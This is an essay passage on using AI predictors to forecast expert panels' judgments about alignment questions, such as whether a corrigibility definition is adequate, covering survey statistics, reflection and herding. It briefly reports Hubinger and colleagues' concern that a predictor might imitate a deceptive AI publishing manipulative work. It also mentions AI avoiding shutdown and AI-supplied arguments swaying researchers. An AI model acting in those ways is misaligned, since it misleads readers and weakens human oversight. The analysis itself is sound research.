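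Readers may also want to know what different schools of thought would say. If thirty researchers from four schools answer a survey, there are only seven or eight from each, and the standard error for one school's share of yes votes can be as large as 0.18. With a separate forecast for each school, a reader who disputes the panel's make-up can reweight the schools and see whether the result changes. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, warn that good overall accuracy can conceal weak prediction for a small group. The organiser would therefore have to check the forecasts against real answers from every school, though some schools may have few members to ask.

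Some judgments need far more study than anyone will do for a survey. If fifteen panel members each needed three months to examine a definition, one verdict would take almost four years of working time. A forecast takes about the same effort whether the imagined study lasts an hour or three months, so forecasting could save the most work on these judgments. But the organiser would have the resources to audit very few of these forecasts, and would know very little about their accuracy.

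This list leaves out people who don't answer surveys. A predictor could guess their views from what they have published, but nobody can check those guesses until those people answer, and accuracy on people who do reply may not carry over to people who don't.

Researchers' opinions also change between surveys. When Grace and colleagues surveyed them in the summer of 2022, the year by which machines had a 50% chance of doing every task was 2060. In an October 2023 survey, it was 2047. People could rerun a forecast every week between surveys, but a predictor that had learned from what researchers wrote before 2022 might well have kept giving 2060, and only new answers from real researchers would have revealed the mistake.

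### Correcting many predictions with a few replies

An organiser can combine forecasts with a survey. Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small survey to correct a large number of predictions. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, points out that for estimating an average, the method is algebraically the same as one that survey statisticians published in 1976.

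For example, suppose an organiser has a list of 300 researchers and wants to know what share of them would endorse a definition of corrigibility. The predictor gives a probability of endorsement for each researcher, and these average 0.70. The organiser then asks thirty of the researchers, chosen at random, and all reply. Eighteen endorse the definition, a share of 0.60. The predictor's probabilities for these thirty averaged 0.72, which was 0.12 too high. Subtracting this error from the average for the whole list gives an estimate of 0.70 − 0.12 = 0.58.

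In general,

estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (answer − prediction) among those who replied.

The predictor's optimism doesn't affect the result, because it raises the first term and lowers the second by the same amount. The organiser happened to draw a sample of thirty that the predictor expected to be a little more favourable than the rest of the list. The method adjusts for this, so the result differs slightly from the survey's own 0.60.

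The benefit is a smaller sampling error. If opinion is about evenly divided, the standard error of a survey of thirty people is √(0.25/30), or 0.091. Predictions that have a correlation of ρ with the answers account for a share ρ² of the variation between researchers, and the survey only has to estimate what is left. When the predictor covers many more people than the survey does, the standard error is therefore multiplied by √(1 − ρ²), and n replies are worth

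n / (1 − ρ²).

With a correlation of 0.8, the standard error falls from 0.091 to 0.055, as if about 83 people had replied instead of thirty.

| Correlation between predictions and answers | Standard error with 30 replies | Number of replies this is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.091 | 30 |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 33 |
| 0.5 | 0.079 | 40 |
| 0.8 | 0.055 | 83 |
| 0.95 | 0.029 | 308 |

A forecast adds little to a survey if its predictions correlate only modestly with researchers' actual answers. The correlation also has to be across researchers answering the same question. A predictor that gave all 300 people a 58% chance of endorsing the definition might be exactly right about the total, but it would add nothing to the survey because it wouldn't distinguish likely supporters from likely opponents.

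Wei and Zhu tested how large the benefit is in practice. They took 83 questions from two large American surveys, one mostly about opinions and one about health, and predicted people's answers from facts such as age, education and occupation. This let them make the same predictions for more than three million people in a census survey that didn't include the questions. Using models trained on answers from earlier years helped as much as having 7.5% more respondents on the opinion questions and 12.2% more on the health questions. Using language models helped as much as having less than 3% more respondents on either set. With a 7.5% gain, 30 replies would be as informative as about 32.

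These results may be too pessimistic for alignment researchers. Age and occupation only weakly predict many social and political attitudes, whereas a predictor has much more evidence about the views of a researcher who has written three essays on corrigibility. But nobody seems to have measured the correlation for alignment researchers, and 0.8 may be hard to reach, because many people on a list of 300 will have written nothing on the question, and GPT-3.5 had only limited success at matching individual physicists even when it came close to their average.

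The number of people with predictions matters too. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the squared standard error as

(σ²/n) × (1 − ρ² N/(n + N)),

where σ² is the variance of the answers, n is the number of people who reply and N is the number of others with predictions. With a correlation of 0.8, thirty replies are then worth about 72 if there are 300 others, 59 if there are 100, and 44 if there are only thirty. This formula treats all of these people as a sample from some larger population. If the organiser only wants to know the opinion of the people on a list, and the predictor covers everyone on it, this loss disappears.

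Bad predictions can make the estimate worse than the survey alone. To guard against this, statisticians multiply the predictions by a weight, which they estimate from the replies and which is close to zero if the predictions look useless. For large samples, this never does worse than the survey alone. But Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that statisticians can't estimate the weight accurately from a small survey. They show that for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between predictions and replies is greater than 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.19 for thirty respondents and 0.28 for fifteen. These figures are only a rough guide here, because yes or no answers aren't normally distributed. Mani and colleagues also found that using the same replies to set the weight and to calculate the result tends to make the margin of error too small.

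Random selection is essential because if the organiser asks thirty acquaintances, the predictor's average error on them may be quite different from its error on the other 270. Non-response causes the same problem, and Wei and Zhu warn that the method doesn't by itself correct for it. Suppose half of all researchers would endorse a definition, but those who would are twice as likely to reply. Then two thirds of the replies will be favourable. Well-calibrated predictions with a correlation of 0.8 would lower the estimate from 0.67 to 0.56, because the predictions for the people who replied were more favourable than average. The true share is 0.50, and inviting more people won't remove the remaining error.

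Mozer suggests borrowing other tools from survey statistics, including methods for deciding how many people to ask from each group. An organiser might ask a larger share of the researchers who have published little, because the predictor has the least information about them. Each of their answers would then get less weight, so that the group doesn't count for more than its share of the list.

The same calculation works with questions in place of people. If the predictor has forecast the panel's verdicts on 200 definitions, and the panel then judges a random thirty of them, the organiser can estimate how many of the 200 the panel would endorse. The relevant correlation is then the one across definitions, which is closer to what researchers measured when they compared models' ratings of arguments with experts' ratings. The calculation improves the estimate of the total, but it doesn't show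 which of the other 170 definitions the panel would endorse.

In all of these uses, the method measures researchers' opinion more precisely without making that opinion more accurate. If 58% of researchers endorse a definition because they made the same mistake, a smaller standard error only gives a more precise estimate of how many made it.

### When the minority knows better

One survey method can catch some of the majority's mistakes. Prelec, who proposed the Bayesian truth serum, published it with Sebastian Seung and John McCoy in 2017. Each respondent answers the question and predicts how the others' answers will divide. The organiser then picks the "surprisingly popular" answer, the one that is more common than respondents predicted, even if only a minority chose it.

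Their best-known example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Many people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but they also expect most others to say yes. Nearly everyone therefore predicts a big majority for yes. The actual vote for yes is smaller than predicted, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular. Prelec and colleagues tested the method on state capitals, general knowledge, skin diagnoses and art prices, and it made about a fifth fewer errors than majority voting.

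In the corrigibility example, suppose that 90% of researchers endorse a definition if it is adequate and 60% endorse it if it has a subtle flaw, because only 40% notice the flaw. Suppose also that everyone knows these rates and initially thinks the definition is equally likely to be adequate or flawed. Researchers who endorse the definition then consider it 60% likely to be adequate, so they predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of their colleagues will endorse it. Those who reject it consider it only 20% likely to be adequate, so they predict 66%.

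| | If the definition is adequate | If it is flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Share who endorse it | 90% | 60% |
| Average prediction of that share | 77% | 73% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | "Adequate" | "Inadequate" |

A majority endorses the definition in both cases, so the vote alone would give the wrong answer about the flawed one. The method gets both right because respondents are unsure which case they are in. They predict an endorsement rate between 60% and 90%, while the actual rate is 60% for the flawed definition and 90% for the sound one, so the answer that gets more votes than predicted is correct in each case. Even with fifteen respondents, when a majority would endorse the flawed definition 79% of the time, the surprisingly popular answer would be "inadequate" 91% of the time.

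The numbers are made up, and real researchers won't reason so neatly. The method also depends on some of them noticing the flaw in the definition. If they all miss it because of a shared error, the vote and the predictions will be the same as if the definition were sound.

The surprisingly popular method may also fail in a small field where people know each other's views. If everyone has read the essays on both sides of a dispute about corrigibility, they can predict the vote accurately, and no answer will be surprisingly popular by more than a percentage point or two. People can also mispredict a vote for reasons unrelated to the truth. Respondents to the AE Studio survey overestimated how many of their colleagues expected AGI within five years, which makes "not within five years" the surprisingly popular answer. If they overestimated only because they had heard more from colleagues who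 expected AGI soon, that result would be poor evidence about when AGI will arrive.

Using a predictor's forecast of the vote instead of respondents' predictions would defeat the purpose. For the flawed definition, an accurate predictor would forecast roughly the 60% endorsement that the vote produces, so neither answer would be more popular than expected. The respondents' prediction of 73% is informative because it mixes the vote they would expect for a sound definition with the one they would expect for a flawed one. An inaccurate predictor would produce a gap, but the gap would reflect the predictor's mistakes. For example, if it tends to overestimate how much researchers like fluent writing, "inadequate" would seem surprisingly popular for every fluent definition, including the sound ones.

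The predictor could instead forecast the respondents' predictions, which is a different expert question that an organiser can audit. But in the example, the average prediction is only about thirteen points above the actual vote, so a forecast error of that size would be enough to hide the flaw. The respondents are already answering the survey, and adding their own predictions would take them very little time.

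## Asking what better-informed experts would conclude

If researchers have all missed the same flaw, a survey of them won't reveal it, and neither will an accurate forecast of that survey. One response is to add an informed-expert condition, in which the user asks the predictor what the same researchers would conclude if they had more evidence, arguments or time.

### From a week's study to every argument

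In the running example, the user might ask whether most of a fifteen-member panel would judge the five conditions an adequate definition of corrigibility under one of these conditions:

| The panel answers after | What this would take | Could an organiser check the forecast? |
|---|---|---|
| A week's study | 600 hours of expert time | Yes, for a few definitions a year |
| A year of hostile review, with paid critics looking for counterexamples | About 25,000 hours | Perhaps once |
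| Seeing the results of experiments that nobody has run | The experiments, then the study | Only if somebody runs them |
| Hearing every relevant argument | Nobody knows | No, because nobody could tell when the list was complete |

With experiments, the predictor has to forecast the results as well as the panel's reaction. Suppose somebody plans to train an agent to meet the five conditions and have it write control software for construction machinery. The predictor sees a 30% chance that the agent leaves the machines outside anyone's control. If that happens, it gives the panel a 10% chance of endorsing the definition, and otherwise 50%. The overall forecast is then

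0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.38.

The two separate forecasts are more useful than the 0.38 because an organiser can check whichever one applies once the experiment is over. They also help people decide whether to run the experiment. If both forecasts were 0.38, knowing what the agent did wouldn't help anyone predict the panel's verdict.

### A predicted change of mind

Suppose the predictor gives a 40% chance that the panel would endorse the definition now, but only a 15% chance that it would after a year of hostile review. The second number should affect what we believe today, even if nobody carries out the review.

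The argument relies on the reflection principle, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen introduced in 1984. As Spohn (2023) states it, if your probabilities tomorrow will be such and such, your conditional probabilities today should be the same:

P(H | my later probability of H is r) = r.

It follows that today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities one might have later, which is roughly how Briggs, in *Distorted Reflection*, describes the principle. (The same average was the reason to predict small changes in the Shah contest.)

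*Williams on Accuracy, Reflection, and Conditionalization* (2013) has an example of someone who breaks this rule. The person's probability for a claim is 0.5, but they know that an experiment is about to change it to 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3. A probability of 0.3 is closer than 0.5 to all three, so they should give up the 0.5 before seeing the result.

A reader of the two forecasts can reason in the same way. Suppose the reader would consider the definition 90% likely to be adequate if the panel endorsed it after a year's review, and 5% likely if the panel rejected it, whatever the panel had said before. The reader's probability today should then be

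0.15 × 0.9 + 0.85 × 0.05 = 0.18.

Even if the panel endorsed the definition today, the reader should still think it is probably inadequate. Out of 100 possible cases, the panel endorses the definition now in 40 and after the review in 15. At most, all 15 are among the 40, so a panel that endorses the definition today has no more than a 15/40, or 37.5%, chance of endorsing it after the review. The reader's probability that the definition is adequate should be no higher than that.

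A year of hostile review will expose flaws in many definitions, so the predictor might forecast a fall similar to this one, from 40% to 15%, for most definitions. The fall therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the predictor has detected a flaw in this particular definition.

Panel members have to apply the principle to themselves more carefully than the reader does, because they give verdicts rather than probabilities. A member who thinks the definition is 55% likely to be adequate might vote for it today and expect the review to move that figure to 95% or 15% with equal probability. The average is still 55%, so the member is consistent, but has only an even chance of voting for it again. To tell whether members should already change their minds, the organiser would need a forecast of their probabilities as well as their votes.

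The principle also has exceptions. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resembled the story of Ulysses, who knew that he would stop thinking clearly when he heard the sirens. If Ulysses expects to believe tomorrow that it is safe to steer towards them, that is no reason to believe it today. A year of hostile review could similarly impair a panel's judgment if a tireless critic wears the members down with a bad objection. The 15% would then be an accurate forecast of a mistaken judgment. We should defer to the reviewed panel only if it would reason at least as well as today's panel. Hall's distinction between two kinds of expert implies that knowing more doesn't guarantee this.

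### Definitions that people choose to study

Asking what the panel would say "after a year's study" can mislead, because a predictor that conditions on a fact also infers what else is probably true. Hubinger and colleagues point out that these inferences can be about the past as well as the future. If we learn that somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, we can conclude that it was probably there yesterday.

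Similarly, if a panel has spent a year on a definition, it probably liked the definition to begin with. Suppose the predictor doesn't yet know how the five conditions will strike the panel, and works with these made-up numbers:

| | Looks promising at first | Looks weak at first |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the definition is of this kind | 20% | 80% |
| Chance that the panel then chooses to study it for a year | 50% | 5% |
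| Chance that the panel endorses it after a year's study | 55% | 5% |

If somebody made the panel study the definition regardless of first impressions, the chance of endorsement would be

0.2 × 0.55 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.15.

But the panel would choose to study a promising definition 10 times in 100 and a weak one 4 times in 100. Among the cases where it has studied the definition, the chance of endorsement is therefore

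(10/14) × 0.55 + (4/14) × 0.05 = 0.41.

Statisticians write the first quantity as P(endorse | do(study)) and the second as P(endorse | study). Both can be correct, but someone who wanted the first and received the second would compare 41% with the 40% for today's panel and conclude that further study makes no difference.

The forecast could also be too low if people organise a year of hostile review because they already suspect a flaw. The user therefore can't just subtract a standard correction for optimism.

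One remedy is to describe a study imposed on the panel. For example, the question could say that the organiser picks the definition at random from a list of two hundred and pays the panel to study it for a year, whatever the members think of it. The predictor then learns nothing about the definition's quality from the fact that it was chosen. A predictor built on causal models, as Scientist AI is meant to be, might be able to evaluate an imposed study without the lottery story, provided its causal model is right.

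But imposed studies have disadvantages. Researchers chose to do almost every long study in the predictor's data, so the predictor has few examples of what happens when researchers must spend a year on an idea they would have dropped after an afternoon. They might put in little effort, or reject the definition partly out of irritation. Checking any of these forecasts would also require paying for the year of research.

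### Conditions that are hard to believe

Strong conditions can also change what kind of world the predictor infers. Hubinger and colleagues consider a predictor that receives observations, such as a page of text, and works out what sort of world would have produced them. The obvious explanation is usually right for an ordinary page, but if the page is very strange, the predictor may assign a higher probability to another explanation than to the one the user had in mind.

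They illustrate this with GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", it wrote that no single solution exists. When they presented the same title as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, it wrote as if introducing a real solution. Neither text was necessarily the model's best attempt at the problem, since both were predictions of what a page with that title would contain. These are single examples from an old model, but the reasoning doesn't depend on the model being weak, because a better predictor would be better at inferring where an unlikely page came from.

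Suppose a user writes a page reporting that fifteen named researchers have now considered every relevant argument about the five conditions, and asks the predictor to complete the sentence that gives their verdict. Genuine pages of this kind are extremely rare. If stories, thought experiments and prompts with the same wording are a hundred times as common, the predictor should be about 99% sure that it is reading one of those. Say that the real panel would have a 10% chance of endorsing the definition, and that 80% of the imaginary panels in such texts endorse it. The forecast is then

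0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.80 = 0.79,

which is almost entirely about the habits of people who write such texts.

Hubinger and colleagues think users can largely keep a model from predicting fiction by giving it more observations. For a supposed alignment textbook, they suggest showing that the page was still up on several other days, that it didn't appear on 1 April, and that researchers had signed endorsements of it. Marking every document in the training data with its true date and web address would help too.

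Hubinger and colleagues are more worried about AI authors. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess was evidence of exceptional human players, but by 2022 such a game was almost certainly played by a computer. As AI improves, more kinds of excellent work will be evidence of an AI author. They give the example of a full solution to alignment that appears within a year. The predictor might conclude that a deceptive AI had published it to manipulate its readers, and might then try to write what such an AI would write.

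The strongest informed-expert condition has the same problem. If a panel somehow hears every relevant argument within the next few years, an AI probably supplied most of them, so the forecast could depend on what an AI could persuade fifteen researchers to believe. Extra observations don't help much, because the researchers' endorsements would be genuine even if the arguments were unsound.

A predictor like Scientist AI takes a statement as given instead of reading a page that contains it, so it would not treat the claim that the panel heard all the arguments as fiction. It would still have to infer how that happened. Asking what the panel would conclude after a week's study avoids this problem, since researchers often spend a week studying something.

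### A dilemma

Even a predictor that understood every condition perfectly would face a more basic objection:

1. An informed-expert condition either leaves the panel with mistakes that could change its verdict or removes them all.
2. If some mistakes remain, an accurate forecast will reproduce them.
3. If none remain, the panel will endorse the definition exactly when it is adequate, so the expert question has the same answer as the direct question.
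4. In that case, the predictor has to judge the definition itself, and no organiser can convene the panel to check the forecast.
5. So the expert question either keeps the experts' mistakes or loses its advantage over the direct question.

In the earlier example of a shared blind spot, only 20 of the 36 definitions that won a majority were adequate (56%). If a week's study would expose the flaw in half of the other 16, 20 of the remaining 28 would be adequate (71%). The panel would still endorse eight flawed definitions, but its verdict would be much better evidence than before, and an organiser could still check the forecast.

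The third premise is open to doubt because being informed doesn't guarantee being right. Fifteen people could hear every argument and still give too much weight to a bad one, or might reach different verdicts depending on which argument they heard first. To guarantee the right answer, the user has to assume that the panel also reasons perfectly, but then "the panel would endorse it" just means "it is adequate". Even without that assumption, nobody can convene a panel that has heard every argument.

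The conclusion therefore holds for the strongest condition. For weaker conditions, the dilemma shows only that the panel can't be both infallible and available. A panel could still be available and somewhat better than today's.

### When the ideal verdict makes it true

Some philosophers would accept the third premise and deny that it is a problem. In 1952, Roderick Firth proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. Such an observer knows all the non-ethical facts, among other things. Michael Smith argued in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that what we have reason to do depends on what fully rational versions of ourselves would want us to do. On a similar view of definitions, an adequate definition is just one that ideal experts would endorse, so the ideal panel is always right.

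*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) reports David Enoch's objection that such theories can't explain why they need an ideal panel. Putting a fresh battery in a watch makes sense because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch determined the time, its reading would be correct with any battery. Likewise, if the panel's verdict made a definition adequate, today's verdict would seem to be good enough, and the organiser would have no reason to pay for a week's study.

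Sobel, defending theories of what is good for a person, replies with the example of testing which ice cream somebody likes best. The testers might change the order of the samples and have the person cleanse their palate between flavours. They do this so that the person knows what each flavour is really like before choosing, not to find a fact that is independent of the person's preference.

Defining corrigibility raises some questions like the watch example and others like the ice cream example. Whether an agent could meet all five conditions and still resist shutdown is a factual question about agents, which a panel could get wrong. But whether an agent halfway through constructing a building should stop at once or spend days dismantling its work depends partly on what people want from a correctable machine. More study helps with the first question for Enoch's reason and with the second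 for Sobel's.

Sobel had earlier raised a difficulty for ideal advisers. A person who knew everything relevant to their own good would need to know what it is like to live many different lives, and might evaluate those lives differently depending on which one they had just lived. Making the person forget each life before the next creates new problems. There may be several conflicting fully informed points of view rather than one. Researchers could have the same trouble with definitions. Someone who has spent a year working on Thornley's approach, with its agents that are indifferent to how long they run, may never again see the 2015 list as a newcomer would.

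Even a successful theory of this kind would explain what makes a definition adequate but wouldn't help anyone find out whether a particular definition is adequate. Sobel mentions a common complaint that it would be impossible to know much about what a highly idealised person would want. An organiser who relied on an ideal panel would have the same problem knowing what the panel would conclude.

### Reaching an ideal verdict in small steps

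In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a first attempt to specify ideal judgment precisely enough for a machine to use, though he didn't consider it an adequate way to control AI. Proposals of this type can depend on the decisions of hypothetical people in circumstances very unlike ours, and those people might reach bad conclusions.

Christiano's essay *Implementing our considered judgment* describes a real person working on a question for a few days, who can consult an imaginary oracle. The oracle instantly answers any other question with the answer the same person would have reached after working on it for a few days, again with the oracle's help.

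Let J be the oracle, a function that returns an answer to every question, and let R[J] be the answers that the person reaches when they can consult J. The oracle represents the person's considered judgment if

J = R[J],

which means that further thought, with all of those answers to hand, would change nothing. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one such J exists, if J may include some randomness.

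A panel member with this oracle could ask whether any agent meets the five conditions and still resists shutdown, whether the construction-machinery objection is fatal, and how best to look for objections that nobody has raised. Each answer would reflect the answers to further questions, so in a few days the panel member could draw on work that would otherwise take years.

The predictor serves as the oracle. In 99% of cases, it predicts what the person would have answered. In the other 1%, chosen at random, the person does the work, and the result is added to the predictor's training data. This auditing makes the proposal the most promising reply to the dilemma. The final verdict may be far beyond what anyone could reach unaided, but each forecast is about a few days' work that a real person might be asked to do.

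However, the audit can't detect every error. In the essay's example, someone uses the oracle to analyse chess but forgets that positions can repeat. The evaluations of two positions may then depend on each other, and any value will pass the audit as long as it is the same for both.

Disputes about definitions could easily contain loops like this. Suppose a member will call the definition adequate if the oracle dismisses the main criticism, and will dismiss the criticism if the oracle calls the definition adequate. The answers "adequate" and "dismissed" are consistent with each other, and so are "inadequate" and "upheld". In every audit, the member will confirm whichever pair the predictor started with.

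The essay also considers a four-year-old who consults the oracle about political economy. The child's considered judgment would be no better than their first reaction, because they wouldn't know which questions to ask. Christiano thinks adults are probably in a better position, since they know to ask how to approach a question and have time to use the answer. That seems right for chess and mathematics, but we can't rule out that researchers thinking about corrigibility are more like the child, and that their shared error stops them from asking the right question.

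Another problem is choosing which questions to audit. If the organiser generated them at random, nearly all would be gibberish, and a predictor could answer 99.999% correctly while getting every meaningful one wrong. A person who received a sensible question from 100,000 coin flips might also suspect "something fishy" and answer oddly. Christiano's solution is to audit the kinds of questions that come up when people use the oracle. The essay assumes an extremely good predictor, so it describes a goal more than a method anyone could use now.

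### How much do informed people change their minds?

All of these proposals matter more if extra information would change experts' verdicts. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* with 22 people who strongly disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The eleven "concerned" participants were experts in the field, and the eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts. Over eight weeks in April and May 2023, they read background material, discussed it online and on video calls, and looked for questions that would settle their disagreement. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours, and the median concerned participant for 31.

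| Median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |

The gap between the two groups' median estimates narrowed by about five percentage points, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The concerned group's final estimate was still about 170 times the sceptics'. Many participants didn't attribute changes in their estimates to arguments they had heard during the project. The institute's earlier persuasion tournament had produced a similar stalemate after four months.

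Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result. The groups also agreed on some of the forecasts one might have expected them to dispute. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would exceed human cognitive performance on nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. But the median sceptic expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2450, while the median concerned participant expected this in 2045.

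The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would change their estimates the most. One of the best was whether METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, or a similar organisation would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. For a typical pair of opponents, they expected the answer to one of the top questions to close only about 1.2 points of a 22.7-point gap.

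The sceptics generally found theoretical arguments for AI risk unpersuasive, but said that real demonstrations of dangerous abilities would change their minds. If a panel includes such people, one experiment could change its verdict much more than a year of argument, but nobody has a decisive experiment for conceptual alignment questions.

The study probably understates how far an ordinary panel would move. The organisers picked people because they disagreed strongly, and asked them for a forecast about the rest of the century. The sceptics tended to start by assuming that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what has often happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived. People can move further on narrower questions. The experts who rated short critiques for Cooper and colleagues resolved most of their large disagreements in a single discussion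 of seven or eight hours.

So an organiser shouldn't assume that more study produces agreement, or that a predictor that forecasts big changes of mind is more insightful than one that forecasts small ones. Both groups also said it would be highly informative to learn whether their peers had changed their minds. If panel members share this attitude, part of any predicted shift may come from members following their colleagues.

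### Study periods short enough to check

Real panels can study a definition for a day or a week, so organisers can test how well a predictor forecasts the effects of study over that range. They could choose definitions at random, then randomly assign some researchers to spend a day on each and others a week. Because the definitions would be imposed, researchers couldn't inflate the results by choosing ones they like. Using different people for the two periods would also avoid the problem that people may be reluctant to withdraw a verdict they have already announced.

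The expert time needed depends on how much difference further study makes. Suppose 40% of researchers' answers are favourable after a day and 15% after a week. If the answers are independent, the organiser needs about 46 for each period, or 2,200 hours of expert time, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the share falls only to 30%, the organiser needs about 350 for each period, or 17,000 hours. A panel with 4,800 hours a year could complete the first comparison in under six months, but would need three and a half years for the second.

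Accurate predictions over this range would be some evidence of accuracy over longer periods. Suppose the predictor forecasts a 40% chance of endorsement after a day, 30% after a week and 15% after a year. If audits show that it usually gets the change between a day and a week right, its one-year estimate deserves more trust. But some counterexamples take months to construct, and a one-week study can't test whether the predictor anticipates those. The organiser could occasionally pick a definition at random for a three-month review, although a few such reviews would detect a problem only if the predictor was badly wrong.

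For longer periods of reflection, the user can ask the predictor which objection is likely to change the panel's mind. If it produces one, the panel can examine that objection now, and the user doesn't have to rely on a forecast of what the members would think after a year.

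## Herding when researchers see the forecast

A forecast of a panel's verdict is useful only if people can see it, and once it is public, the panel members can see it too. Some may then vote for the predicted verdict. This is herding, in which experts move towards a known or predicted group view and give up their independent judgment.

### A bad forecast that scores well

Suppose that each of the fifteen members judging the five conditions has a 45% chance of favouring them. The chance that at least eight members favour them is then 35%. But the predictor overestimates the members' support, and the organiser publishes a forecast of 80%.

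Some members read the forecast before they vote, and three of them vote yes because of it. One thinks the forecast may reflect something they missed, another doesn't want to be in the minority, and the third hasn't finished the reading. Everyone else votes as they would have without the forecast.

| Members who defer to the forecast | Chance of endorsement | Expected Brier score of the 80% forecast |
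|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| 6 | 0.96 | 0.06 |

If six members defer to a bad forecast, it gets an excellent score. The next panel then has more reason to trust the predictor, so more of its members may defer. The rule for the corrigibility example wouldn't prevent this, because it doesn't stop members from reading a published forecast.

The votes may also end up in the predictor's training data. Bengio and colleagues allow developers to add later observations to the training data for a new predictor. The new predictor would then learn from votes that the old one had influenced, and it could account for that influence only if the records showed which members had seen the forecast.

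### How careful people end up copying

Panel members can herd even if they care only about being right. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) describes people who face the same decision one after another. An informational cascade begins when somebody's best choice is to follow the people before them, regardless of their own evidence. Abhijit Banerjee published a similar model the same year.

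Suppose eleven researchers judge in turn whether a definition is adequate, and it is equally likely to be adequate or inadequate. Each researcher's own examination leads to the right conclusion 70% of the time. They can see earlier verdicts but not the reasons for them. A researcher who finds the evidence evenly balanced tosses a fair coin.

The first researcher has only their own conclusion to go on. If the second reaches the same conclusion, they vote the same way. If not, the two conclusions cancel out and the second tosses a coin. The first two verdicts are therefore

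- both right with probability 0.7 × (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.595,
- both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195,
- different with probability 0.21.

If the first two researchers both endorse the definition, it is about 75% likely to be adequate. A third researcher who examines it and finds it inadequate should lower this to 57%, which is still more than half, so they endorse it too. They would have endorsed it whatever they found, so their vote gives the fourth researcher no new information. The fourth and everyone after them are therefore in the same position as the third. If the first two verdicts differ, they cancel out, and the third researcher is in the same position as the first.

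A cascade almost certainly begins before the eleventh researcher votes, and the chance that it settles on the right answer is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75%. For researchers who are right with probability p, the general formula is

p(p + 1) / (2(1 − p + p²)).

If the eleven had voted independently, the majority would have been right 92% of the time. If researchers broke ties by following their own conclusion instead of tossing a coin, the sequence's accuracy would rise, but only to 84%.

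People sometimes herd when the stakes are high. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021), a survey of the research, cites evidence that patients have turned down good donor kidneys because earlier patients in the queue refused them. It also cites field experiments in which financial professionals in Chicago followed other people's mistaken choices instead of their own information. Alignment researchers usually publish reasons with their verdicts, so a reader can check an argument instead of counting votes. The cascade model therefore fits them less well, but it fits a published probability very well.

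### A forecast that makes each member better and the panel worse

A forecast can start a cascade before anybody has voted. Suppose it points to the right answer about the definition 72% of the time, compared with 70% for each of the eleven researchers. A researcher who disagrees with the forecast should think it slightly more likely to be right than their own judgment, and so should follow it. If all eleven do this, the panel is right 72% of the time, even if they all vote at once.

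The panel's vote would also be unanimous. A reader who thought the eleven panelists had voted independently would calculate odds of about 11,000 to one that they were right, but the true odds are less than three to one.

A forecast that is right 95% of the time instead makes the panel more accurate, because a panel that copies it does better than an independent majority. In this example, any forecast that is right between 70% and 92% of the time makes each member more accurate but the panel less accurate. Evidence that each member would do better by following the forecast is therefore not enough to justify showing it to the panel.

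### Experiments on seeing other people's answers

*How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues, 2011) reports an experiment with 144 students in Zurich. In groups of twelve, the students answered six factual questions, such as how many murders were registered in Switzerland in 2006. They answered each question five times and earned money for answers close to the truth. Between rounds, they saw the group's average for two of the questions, everyone's answers for another two, and nothing for the other two.

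When students saw other people's answers, their own moved closer together, but the group's combined estimate didn't become significantly more accurate. The answers also tended to shift so that the truth lay nearer the edge of their range, and the students became more confident. The experiment involved no discussion, no named experts and no reward for agreeing. Panel members with reputations to protect might conform more than the students did.

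The psychologist Simon Farrell objected that individual students' answers had improved. In *Reply to Farrell* (2011), Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues explain that this is compatible with their result, because

error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity,

where the errors are squared and diversity is the average squared distance from the group's average. For example, suppose the truth is 100 and three people guess 60, 80 and 130. After seeing one another's guesses, they change them to 80, 90 and 100. The average individual error falls from 967 to 167, but the group's average is 90 both times. Anyone who consults the three now finds them in close agreement, with the truth at the very top of their range. Rauhut and colleagues call this "collective tunnel vision."

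Farrell's point matters if the aim is for each researcher to have accurate beliefs, but an organiser who wants to learn from the panel's combined judgment has more reason to worry about the lost diversity.

Becker, Brackbill and Centola reported in 2017 that social influence reliably improved group estimates in decentralised networks, where nobody has much more influence than anyone else. Estimates got worse in centralised networks, according to Northwestern University's *How does network structure influence the wisdom of crowds?*, a short summary of that work. A published forecast is about as centralised as influence can be, since everyone sees the same number.

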